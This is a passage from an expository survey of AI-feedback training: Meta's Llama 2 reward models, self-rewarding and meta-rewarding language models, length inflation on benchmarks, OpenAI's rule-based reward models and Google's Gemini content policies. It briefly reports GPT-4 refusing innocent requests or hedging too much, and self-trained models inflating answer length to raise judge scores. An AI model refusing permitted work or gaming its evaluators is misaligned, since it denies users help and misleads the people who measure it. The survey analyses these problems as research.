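Meta collected labels for helpfulness and safety separately, because detailed instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. It then trained a reward model for each. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the gap was much smaller, with the safety model at 64.5% and the helpfulness model at 62.8%, perhaps because Meta had included some safety labels in the helpfulness model's training data.

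During RL, each answer received one of the two scores. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, the reward before a final rescaling was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A very helpful answer with a safety score of 0.1 therefore scored only 0.1 overall. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta also tagged risky prompts in advance, presumably because the threshold missed so many.

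Touvron and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same test pairs, with a one-line request to choose the better answer. It agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs, about five or six points below Meta's models. Meta's models had an advantage because they had learned from the same annotators' labels. Still, the result gave Meta little reason to replace its annotators with GPT-4.

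### Why Meta kept buying labels

As the chat model improved, the existing labels became less useful. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's answers change, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning.

Meta trained five RLHF versions this way. The early ones used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model is fine-tuned on it. Meta added PPO at the end. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by training on the best answers from all earlier versions. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller Llama 2 Chat models learned from those answers through distillation.

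The comparisons became harder as the model improved. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. The reward models were barely better than guessing on the closest pairs:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
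| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Later labels probably improved the reward models less per pair than earlier ones did. But accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped at 1.4 million comparisons, so more human labels could have improved it further.

Many on the team had preferred written demonstrations to comparisons. They changed their minds partly because they checked 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Touvron and colleagues give two reasons for valuing comparisons. Annotators vary widely in how well they write, and a model that imitates them also learns from their worst answers. They are more consistent when they choose between two answers, and they can recognize an answer better than any they could write.

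These are good reasons to collect comparisons instead of demonstrations, but they don't show that a person has to make the comparisons. The second argument could apply to a language model too, although Yang and colleagues' small LLaMA was better at writing harmless replies than at judging them.

### Written guidance for people and for the model

Meta's annotators had much more written guidance on harm than Anthropic's crowdworkers. Their safety guidelines listed three areas of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behavior, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine or law. They also listed ways to provoke a bad answer, such as false premises, role-play and deliberate misspellings. Under the guidelines, a good response addressed any immediate danger first, then explained the risks, then gave further information if possible. Meta revised the guidelines as it found new risks.

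Applicants to be annotators had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. The comparisons therefore reflect Meta's standards as well as the annotators' preferences. The safety guidelines resemble a constitution in content, but people applied them rather than a model.

Meta also gave the model some written guidance directly, through context distillation. It put a short instruction, such as one telling the model it is a safe and responsible assistant, before a risky prompt and collected the answer. It then fine-tuned the model on the prompt and answer without the instruction, as in Self-Align. The instructions were worded from templates, with adjectives such as "respectful" and "wise".

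More specific instructions worked better. For a request to spread disinformation, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim, give evidence against it, and point the user to other sources. But when the model's original answer was good, the added instruction could make the new answer vague and preachy. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. These scores were a form of AI feedback from a model trained on human labels.

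### How self-rewarding works

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, were less optimistic about human comparison. They argue that human ability may limit what a reward model can learn, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. Their solution is to use one model as both policy and judge, so that training may improve both. It works as follows:

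1. **Seed training.** The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 70B base model on 3,200 human-written answers from OpenAssistant and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers without giving scores or reasons. A model trained on the 3,200 answers wrote those, and the researchers kept them only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the volunteers had. The result is called M1.
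2. **New prompts.** Llama 2 Chat 70B wrote new prompts from eight examples.
3. **Answers and scores.** M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers averaged the three scores.
4. **Pairs.** The answer with the highest average became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest average the rejected one. If all the averages were equal, the researchers dropped the prompt.
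5. **DPO.** Training M1 on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and scored answers of its own, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M3.

The paper counts three iterations, but the first is ordinary SFT, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice.

The scoring prompt awards up to five points, one for each criterion an answer meets. The first is for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, complete and well-organized answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for an expert answer tailored to the user with nothing superfluous. No point is specifically for being correct or harmless. The judge justifies its total in up to 100 words before giving the score.

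Suppose, for example, that four answers receive these scores:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |

The preference pair is A over C. Averaging scores helps because the model gave many answers a 4, so single scores would often tie.

The format of the scoring prompt greatly affected how often the model agreed with people. With the additive prompt, M1's predecessor, trained only on the 3,200 answers, put pairs of answers in the same order as people 65.1% of the time. With a prompt that asked it to choose one of five described levels of quality, it did so 26.6% of the time. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many answers received equal scores.

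The model produced its own preference labels, but the method also relied on two other assistants. Llama 2 Chat, which had been through Meta's full RLHF program, wrote the new prompts. The researchers decided when to stop DPO by having Claude 2 compare successive versions of the model on 253 validation prompts.

### Results by round

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
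| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, math, coding and reasoning only | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

M3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). But M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and GPT-4 graded the answers with no correction for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the result. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that each successive version had a larger lead over the model trained only on the human-written answers. This check was small, and people often prefer longer answers too.

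The model's skill in math and reasoning hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also found, as Hugging Face had with Zephyr, that adding only the best-scored answers to the training data, without worse ones for contrast, did not help.

The paper's most distinctive claim is that the model got better at judging, but most of that improvement came from human data. The 1,630 scoring examples, which the researchers had filtered with human rankings, raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training together added 3.0 points. The test set had 541 answers, or roughly 500 pairs, which is too few to be confident of a gain that small. Other measures of ranking accuracy mostly rose too, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had generally improved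 at following instructions.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes its results as preliminary and includes no safety tests or checks for reward hacking. It suggests using the same procedure with a judge that scores safety, which would bring the method closer to constitutional AI.

### What Meta used for Llama 3

Meta researchers co-wrote RLCD, which labels preference pairs without human annotators, in the same month that Llama 2 came out. The company was studying cheaper labels while it paid for human ones, and it continued to do both, so self-rewarding models were a smaller change for Meta than the dates suggest.

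For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta again had annotators compare answers from two models and rate the difference on a four-point scale. Annotators could now edit the better answer, which gave some prompts three ranked answers. Meta ran six rounds, collecting new labels for each. It trained a reward model on the human comparisons and used DPO for the final stage of each round. It discarded pairs in which annotators had rated one answer only slightly or marginally better, which had become common during work on Llama 2.

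AI judges helped select the SFT data instead. Versions of Llama 3 scored examples for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and the reward model scored them separately. The two scores often differed, so Meta kept an example if either was high. For some of the coding data, Llama 3 gave one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers that earned both points. At first this made the trained model worse, because the filter removed too many answers to hard problems. Meta then revised the answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

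Meta also found a limit to learning from self-generated data. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved when trained on code written by a stronger model, but training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own code didn't help and sometimes hurt. Meta overcame this by running the code and giving the model the error messages. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on code, so it doesn't contradict the chat results of Yuan and colleagues, but it suggests that the strongest model in a family needs some outside check on its output.

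### Training the judge as well

By July 2024, researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University had found that self-rewarding does not directly teach the model to judge better, because its training pairs contain answers to users but no judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this makes progress stall, and adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares its own judgments.

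The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times with the five-point prompt. The researchers used the answer whose scores varied most to train the judge, because the model was least certain about it. The model then compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and picked the one that applied the rubric better. If it favored whichever judgment came first, wins from the first position counted for less. For instance, if the first judgment won 70% of the time, a win from first position counted as 0.3 and a win from second as 0.7. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

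To stop answers from getting longer, the researchers treated nearly equal scores as ties and broke them by length. Suppose the scores for a prompt's answers run from 2.6 to 4.6 and the tolerance is 20% of that range. The preferred answer is then the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 3.0.

The results below are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates with the benchmark's later correction for length:

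| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The same with a meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so longer answers can't explain the gains. Self-rewarding with length control accounts for most of the improvement, and the meta-judge adds about four points. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, but the gap was widest after the fourth.

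The paper stresses that the training used no human data beyond the seed model and the scoring examples. But the seed model was Llama 3 Instruct, the product of Meta's six rounds of human labeling. The experiment shows that self-judging can improve a model after RLHF, but not whether it could replace RLHF.

### Why self-rewarding stalls

Without length control, self-rewarding can appear to work when it doesn't. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the standard method for three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct:

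| Round | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The uncorrected win rate rose in every round. After correction for length, the model improved in the first round and then lost nearly all of that gain. Yuan and colleagues had reported only uncorrected win rates, and their model's responses had lengthened even more, so some of M3's improvement may also have come from longer responses.

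Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the judge. A model trained with DPO can also rate an answer by its implicit reward, without a judging prompt. In a model built on the Mistral 7B base, this reward and the prompted judge disagreed on about half of all pairs, as they would if the judge were guessing. The judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models was also only about 50%, compared with about 60% for the judge in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

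Their remedy penalizes the model when its two ratings disagree, and uses a pair for DPO only when they agree. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the corrected win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds. The researchers also switched to comparing answers directly, with four versions of the prompt, and added a penalty for length, so consistency may not explain the whole gain. In a test on the other model, a final round without the consistency penalty still gained 4.2 points, compared with 6.4 for the full method. Pairs on which the two ratings agreed were more often labeled correctly, but both ratings come from the same model and can be wrong together.

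A second explanation for stalling is that the preferred and rejected answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score both sets of answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold because the model's worst answers improved along with its best. Meta's annotators had the same problem earlier, when Llama 2 Chat's answers became hard to tell apart.

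The effect on training follows from DPO's gradient, the direction in which each update moves the model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. The bracketed term is the change that would make the winner more likely, minus the change that would make the loser more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same to the model, these changes nearly cancel and the update is close to zero.

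Wang and colleagues keep the answers apart by taking them from different versions of the model. The rejected answer usually comes from the original SFT model, which doesn't improve. For the preferred answer, they first train a temporary model one step ahead and use its best answer if the current model scores it higher than its own. Because each round trains two models, they ran two rounds instead of four. These are the best length-corrected win rates:

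| Model | SFT | Self-rewarding | With past and future answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from either method, which fits the other evidence that weak models make poor judges. At 8 billion parameters, the rejected answers from the past produced most of the extra gain. Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving in its fourth round, so Wang and colleagues' word "collapse" seems too strong.

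Their experiment also relied more on other models than the name suggests. The examples that taught the model to judge came from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o then filtered them. The paper calls UltraFeedback's ratings human, but GPT-4 produced them. When the researchers replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's own judgments with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both methods did better. A developer with access to a good outside judge therefore has little reason to prefer self-judging, except perhaps cost or licensing.

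### A theory without a judge

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. To make the mathematics manageable, they replace the judge's score with the model's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$. This reward uses no scoring prompt or rubric, and it is higher for answers the model was already more likely to give.

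Put into the reweighting formula behind DPO, this reward means that each round raises the old probabilities to a power and rescales them:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities. A model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would give them 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 87%, 11% and 2% after two.

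Fu and colleagues measure how uncertain a model is at the start by the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer:

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

They prove that, in the worst case, a single round is unreliable unless the number of training examples is large compared with $\kappa_0$. This condition is hard to meet for long answers. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, then $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000, several times the number of pairs in either of Yuan and colleagues' DPO rounds. Over repeated rounds, the effect of this poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples per round.

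But "error" here means that the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. The proof guarantees that the model becomes confident, even if that answer is wrong. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards worked surprisingly well on reasoning tasks, where a capable model's most likely answer is often correct. Their proof doesn't cover a judge with a rubric, which can rate an answer highest even if the model was unlikely to give it. The evidence for that version is still experimental and depends heavily on how well the model can judge before self-training begins.

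## What the judges were told: prompts, rubrics and company reports

The five-point prompt for Meta's self-rewarding models awarded no point for avoiding harm, and researchers gave other AI judges of the period similar instructions. The published prompts largely support the conclusion that AI feedback spread through open research without the written constitution that gave Anthropic's method its name. That conclusion may not hold for commercial models, because OpenAI and Google both used written rules about harm when they trained GPT-4 and Gemini.

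### Constitutions, rubrics and bare requests

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two answers to a question about where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 declined because it didn't help people get harmful products. A later version warned about smoking, then suggested discount stores and duty-free shops. An AI judge could choose either answer, depending on its instructions.

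A bare request tells the judge only to pick the better answer, so the judge relies on standards from its earlier training. A rubric gives criteria for each score or label, such as whether the answer is a refusal and whether it contains prohibited content. This leaves less to the judge, but the rubric's writer has to foresee the kinds of answer that will come up. A constitution sets out general principles, such as Anthropic's appeal to what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. These principles apply to any topic, but the judge still has to work out what such a person would say.

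A quality criterion concerns how well an answer does what the user asked, while a value can count against an answer even when the user got what they wanted. Honesty falls in between, since most users want true answers but some would prefer flattery. The length of a text doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Google's detailed instructions for judging summaries run to several paragraphs and never mention harm, while RLCD's two-word description "ethical response" states a value.

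### The texts behind ten systems

| System | Who labeled or chose | Text that guided the choice | Values or quality | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 | Requests to pick an answer, two with a preference about length | Quality | Yes, with the code |
| Google's study | PaLM 2 | Four criteria for summaries; one-sentence requests for conversation | Quality for summaries; honesty and harm named but not defined for conversation | Yes |
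| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four rubrics with scores from 1 to 5 | Quality, plus truthfulness and honesty | One rubric in the paper |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | A request to rank seven answers by comparing pairs | Unclear | Rankings, yes; criteria unclear |
| Self-Align | No judge; LLaMA wrote the answers | 16 principles and five examples | Both | Yes |
| SALMON | The model before RL, then a reward model | Ten principles for labeling, 14 for RL | Both | Yes |
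| RLCD | No judge; the prompts fixed the labels | Pairs of short descriptions | Values for harmlessness, quality for other tasks | Yes |
| Hugging Face recipe | No judge; the revision always won | Anthropic's principles | Values | Yes |
| GPT-4 | People, plus GPT-4 as a classifier | Rubrics on refusals and prohibited content | Values, as specific rules | One example |
| Gemini | People, plus a language model that revised and chose answers | Variants of Google's content policies | Values | Summaries only |

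Six of the ten systems still used text that states values. Three of the six, Self-Align, RLCD and Hugging Face's, used their principles to produce answers and had no AI judge. AlpacaFarm, Google's study and UltraFeedback had AI judges, but the judges' instructions were mostly about quality. SALMON, GPT-4 and Gemini were the only systems whose developers had a model assess answers against written values, as Anthropic had, and only SALMON's developers published the full text.

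These ten cases can't show how common each practice was, because several are well known because they used principles. How widely others used their results is better evidence. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses without a criterion for harm, while SALMON's synthetic labels were never released. Open chat models therefore adopted AI feedback mostly without a constitution.

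### What counted as better in the research prompts

AlpacaFarm's AI labels were supposed to match those of crowdworkers, who had no set of values to apply. Dubois and colleagues suggested that the crowdworkers consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which response they preferred "based on your aesthetics", but ultimately asked them to use their own judgment and preference.

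ChatGPT handled this kind of task badly. It often replied that neither answer was better because the choice depended on personal preferences, even though the researchers had told it to choose. That reply was reasonable, since the question stated no standard, but useless as a label, so the researchers made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output.

For helpfulness, Lee and colleagues told PaLM 2 that it was an expert rater and asked it to pick the most helpful and honest response. For harm, they asked it to pick the most harmful one. They didn't define harm, so the two worked examples in that prompt were the only guide to what it meant.

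In the first example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The reply that explains how to falsify a company's accounts is labelled more harmful than the one that claims "that's not how it works" and asks the user to explain. In the second, a user wants to put ransomware on someone's computer. The reply that recommends remote-access software is labelled more harmful than the one that explains what ransomware is and how to protect against it.

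PaLM 2 could learn from these examples that instructions for a crime are harmful. It could also learn that an evasive reply is acceptable, although Anthropic's constitutional AI was partly meant to reduce evasion. Neither example covers prejudice, medical advice or political controversy, where people disagree much more about what is harmful.

UltraFeedback's rubric for instruction-following measures only how well an answer meets the user's request, so a competent guide to burglary could earn the full 5 points if the user had asked for one. The truthfulness and honesty rubrics wouldn't necessarily lower its total, since the guide could be accurate.

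When Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to critique each answer, they told it not to introduce requirements that weren't in the user's instruction. Anthropic's critiques, by contrast, pointed out harms that the user had never asked the model to avoid.

### GPT-4's rule-based reward models

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly with RLHF. The model still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, refused innocent requests or hedged too much. OpenAI says this can happen when the instructions to human labelers are not specific enough.

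Its remedy was a set of rule-based reward models (RBRMs). Despite the name, these were not separately trained reward models. Each was GPT-4 itself, prompted with a rubric that people had written and no worked examples. The process had four steps:

1. **Sorting prompts.** OpenAI took most of the prompts from user traffic, with consent, and added some from red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behavior) and some that models had written. Models and human reviewers sorted them into content categories.
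2. **Answering.** The GPT-4 policy answered a prompt during PPO training.
3. **Classifying.** The RBRM received the answer, the rubric and sometimes the prompt. It might classify the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, prohibited content, or a safe answer that wasn't a refusal.
4. **Rewarding.** On requests for harmful content, the policy earned extra reward for refusing. On requests known to be safe, it earned extra reward for not refusing.

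The sample rubric in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the message is a refusal, gives reasons, and contains harmful content. The classifier then chooses from 18 options, lettered A to R, and explains its choice. Option A covers a bare apology that starts with "I" and doesn't mention reasons, safety, laws or OpenAI's policies. Option B covers a refusal that explains which safety setting is responsible. Further options separate extremist content from other harmful content.

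This rubric distinguishes styles of refusal in more detail than any of Anthropic's constitutional principles, but it doesn't explain why one style would be better. OpenAI also didn't publish how much reward each letter earned, and those rewards determine much of the value judgment. A developer could use the same 18 options to train an assistant that always explains its refusals or one that never does, depending on the rewards.

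The classifier's reward was added to that of the ordinary reward model, which might prefer a detailed harmful answer. OpenAI therefore rewrote some of the conflicting preference data and calculated how much weight the RBRMs needed. It gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + w\,c(x,y)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $c$ is the classifier's reward and $w$ is its weight. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb. The reward model gives a detailed answer 2.0 and a refusal 0.5, while the classifier gives them −1 and +1. The totals are $2.0 - w$ and $0.5 + w$, so the refusal wins only if $w$ is greater than 0.75.

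OpenAI also added synthetic examples of the desired refusals to the supervised fine-tuning data, because reinforcement learning can reward a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it. To reduce unnecessary refusals, it had its models rewrite prohibited requests into acceptable ones that stayed as close as possible to the originals. Rule-based reward models (RBRMs) then checked that GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

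OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. These figures reflect all the safety measures together, as well as other differences between the two models. To tell how much the rubrics contributed, people outside OpenAI would need results for a GPT-4 trained without RBRMs.

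OpenAI described a later version of the method more fully in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) and released code. The new version breaks a rubric into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a statement of inability to comply. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and written rules determine which combinations rank highest when the right response is a hard refusal, a softer refusal or compliance. The system used 18 to 23 features for each type of response, which took OpenAI even further toward specific rules.

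### Why GPT-4 appeared on lists of constitutional AI

A table in Sun and colleagues' Self-Align paper lists GPT-4's training methods as SFT, RLHF and constitutional AI, citing OpenAI. OpenAI didn't use the term "constitutional AI" for its classifiers. It cited a paper by Perez and colleagues as related work, along with one by Glaese and colleagues, who had trained a DeepMind chatbot with written rules and human judgments.

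The listing probably comes from a broad definition. Sun and colleagues treat "Constitutional AI (CAI) or self-critique" as a single approach, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers, and they cite both Anthropic and OpenAI for it. OpenAI had used self-critique, though for a different purpose from the RBRMs. It wanted to reduce closed-domain hallucinations, which are details the model invents in tasks where it should rely only on the text it was given.

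GPT-4 first answered a prompt, then listed any hallucinations in its answer and rewrote the answer without them. If it found no hallucinations in the new version, OpenAI added the original and the rewrite to the reward model's training data as a preference pair. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, up to five times.

This is close to how Hugging Face later built its preference pairs, but GPT-4 checked for one kind of error rather than applying principles about how an assistant should behave. OpenAI used written rules in one part of GPT-4's training and self-critique in another, and describes RLHF as its primary method. Listing GPT-4 under constitutional AI is understandable, but it makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods look more alike than they were.

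OpenAI says its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. Those measures included both self-critique and comparisons based on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, so the gain can't all be attributed to self-critique.

### Google's content policies as constitutions

Google acknowledged Anthropic's influence more openly. Its technical report *Gemini*, published in December 2023 and later expanded, describes a way of producing safety data "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI".

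Google first listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and ungrounded medical advice. Policy experts, engineers, automated tests and language models supplied requests that might lead to each type. A language model then revised answers to these requests and chose between several candidates. Its instructions included variants of Google's content policies, which the company calls "constitutions". These differed by type of harm. For controversial subjects such as elections, the model was to take a neutral point of view.

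Google used the resulting answers for SFT, together with examples collected from people. For the RL stage, it gathered separate preference data on safety, which it describes as human feedback. The AI judge therefore had a smaller role than in constitutional AI, where an AI judge's labels trained the reward model.

Google's content policies were meant to keep its products from generating material such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for making weapons. Policies like these are better at identifying what to avoid than at describing a helpful alternative. Google acknowledges this problem with the example "I cannot help with that because it violates X policy", which is harmless but doesn't help the user. Some of its guidelines do specify what to provide instead, such as neutral answers based on authoritative facts, or several perspectives where no consensus exists.

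One published example shows how much the text given to a judge can matter. A user asked for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Google's chatbot Bard wrote one, with a call to join a "community of truth seekers". Gemini Pro objected to spreading misinformation, recommended reliable sources, and explained how to label the page if it was satire. Google presents Gemini's answer as safer and more helpful, but Bard's would probably have scored higher under UltraFeedback's rubric for instruction-following.

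The example can't show what the constitutions achieved, because Bard was running on the older PaLM 2. Google also found that text-only safety examples didn't work for harmful requests that included images, so it had to create separate data for them. Training the model on answers that follow a policy evidently didn't teach it to apply that policy to every kind of request.

Google didn't print the constitutions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists six areas that its policies cover, including harassment and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but not the instructions the model received. Neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed what share of the training data or reward came from written rules, so the rules may have produced most of the models' safe behavior or only corrected a few remaining problems. A company that published nothing about constitutions may also have used one, so the evidence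 for 2023 is much better on open research than on commercial models.

### Why researchers left constitutions out

Some researchers gave their reasons, or at least described their work's limits. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study of AI judges "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety", and expect that a modified prompt would extend it to honesty and harmlessness. UltraFeedback's developers deliberately left safety out, and Zephyr's developers postponed it because they lacked suitable data. AlpacaFarm was meant to imitate crowdworkers, and a constitution would have defeated that purpose.

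Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation for why detailed instructions helped on summaries but had mixed effects on conversation. They suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp than the quality of a summary. They were interpreting a result, not explaining why they left out a constitution. They also seem too optimistic about harm, since people often disagree about what is harmful.

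Another likely reason is that GPT-4 had already been trained to a standard, through RLHF and OpenAI's rubrics. Anthropic's judge was usually a plain pretrained model, with no particular tendency to prefer harmless answers until it was given a principle. Researchers who asked GPT-4 for the better answer were probably using some of OpenAI's rules without having to write any. None of the 2023 papers discussed here gives this as its reason, and it doesn't explain Google's short prompts, because the PaLM 2 labeler had been instruction-tuned but not trained with RL.

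The benchmarks also gave researchers little incentive to write down values. AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* carries a notice that the benchmark doesn't evaluate the safety of any model. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that many papers on preference training relied mainly or entirely on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and similar tests. A constitution about harm is unlikely to raise a model's score on ordinary requests, and may lower it by making the model more cautious. Zephyr's developers had raised their model's MT-Bench score by removing the alignment built into their data. Such incentives may have influenced other groups, which would fit what they chose to measure, but this is only an inference.

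### Whether the omission mattered

Leaving out a constitution probably did little harm to the judges' agreement with human raters. Google's detailed instructions changed agreement with people by less than two points, and SALMON's principles changed which answers its reward model preferred without making it much more accurate. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (October 2023), Anthropic's researchers found that a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could produce a fairly harmless assistant, though more specific principles gave better control over particular harms.

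Agreement with raters is a poor test of a constitution, since one reason to write one is to hold a model to a standard that the raters may not share. OpenAI's experience is more relevant. It blamed vague instructions to human labelers for some of GPT-4's bad answers and unnecessary refusals, and wrote detailed rubrics to correct them. OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect, but it could examine both the human labels and the resulting model, so its diagnosis deserves some weight.

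Zephyr and Tülu 2 also suggest that UltraFeedback's lack of a criterion for harm mattered for safety. Both models learned from its labels, yet Zephyr gave toxic answers far more often, apparently because the labels left each model's safety to its earlier training. A criterion for harm would also have needed harmful requests in the data, because a judge can't reward a good refusal if no request calls for one.

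An AI judge may not follow the constitution it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges, some general-purpose and some built to assess safety. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they were generally unlikely to change a verdict when the prompt's definition of safety conflicted with the one they had already learned. A written definition may therefore have the least effect when it differs from the judge's learned definition, which is when a developer most needs it to work.

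A developer can check whether a judge follows the definition it is given by supplying two conflicting definitions and counting how many verdicts change. SALMON's reversed principles served a similar purpose during training. Few of the other projects could have run this check on their judges' values, because most had not written those values down.
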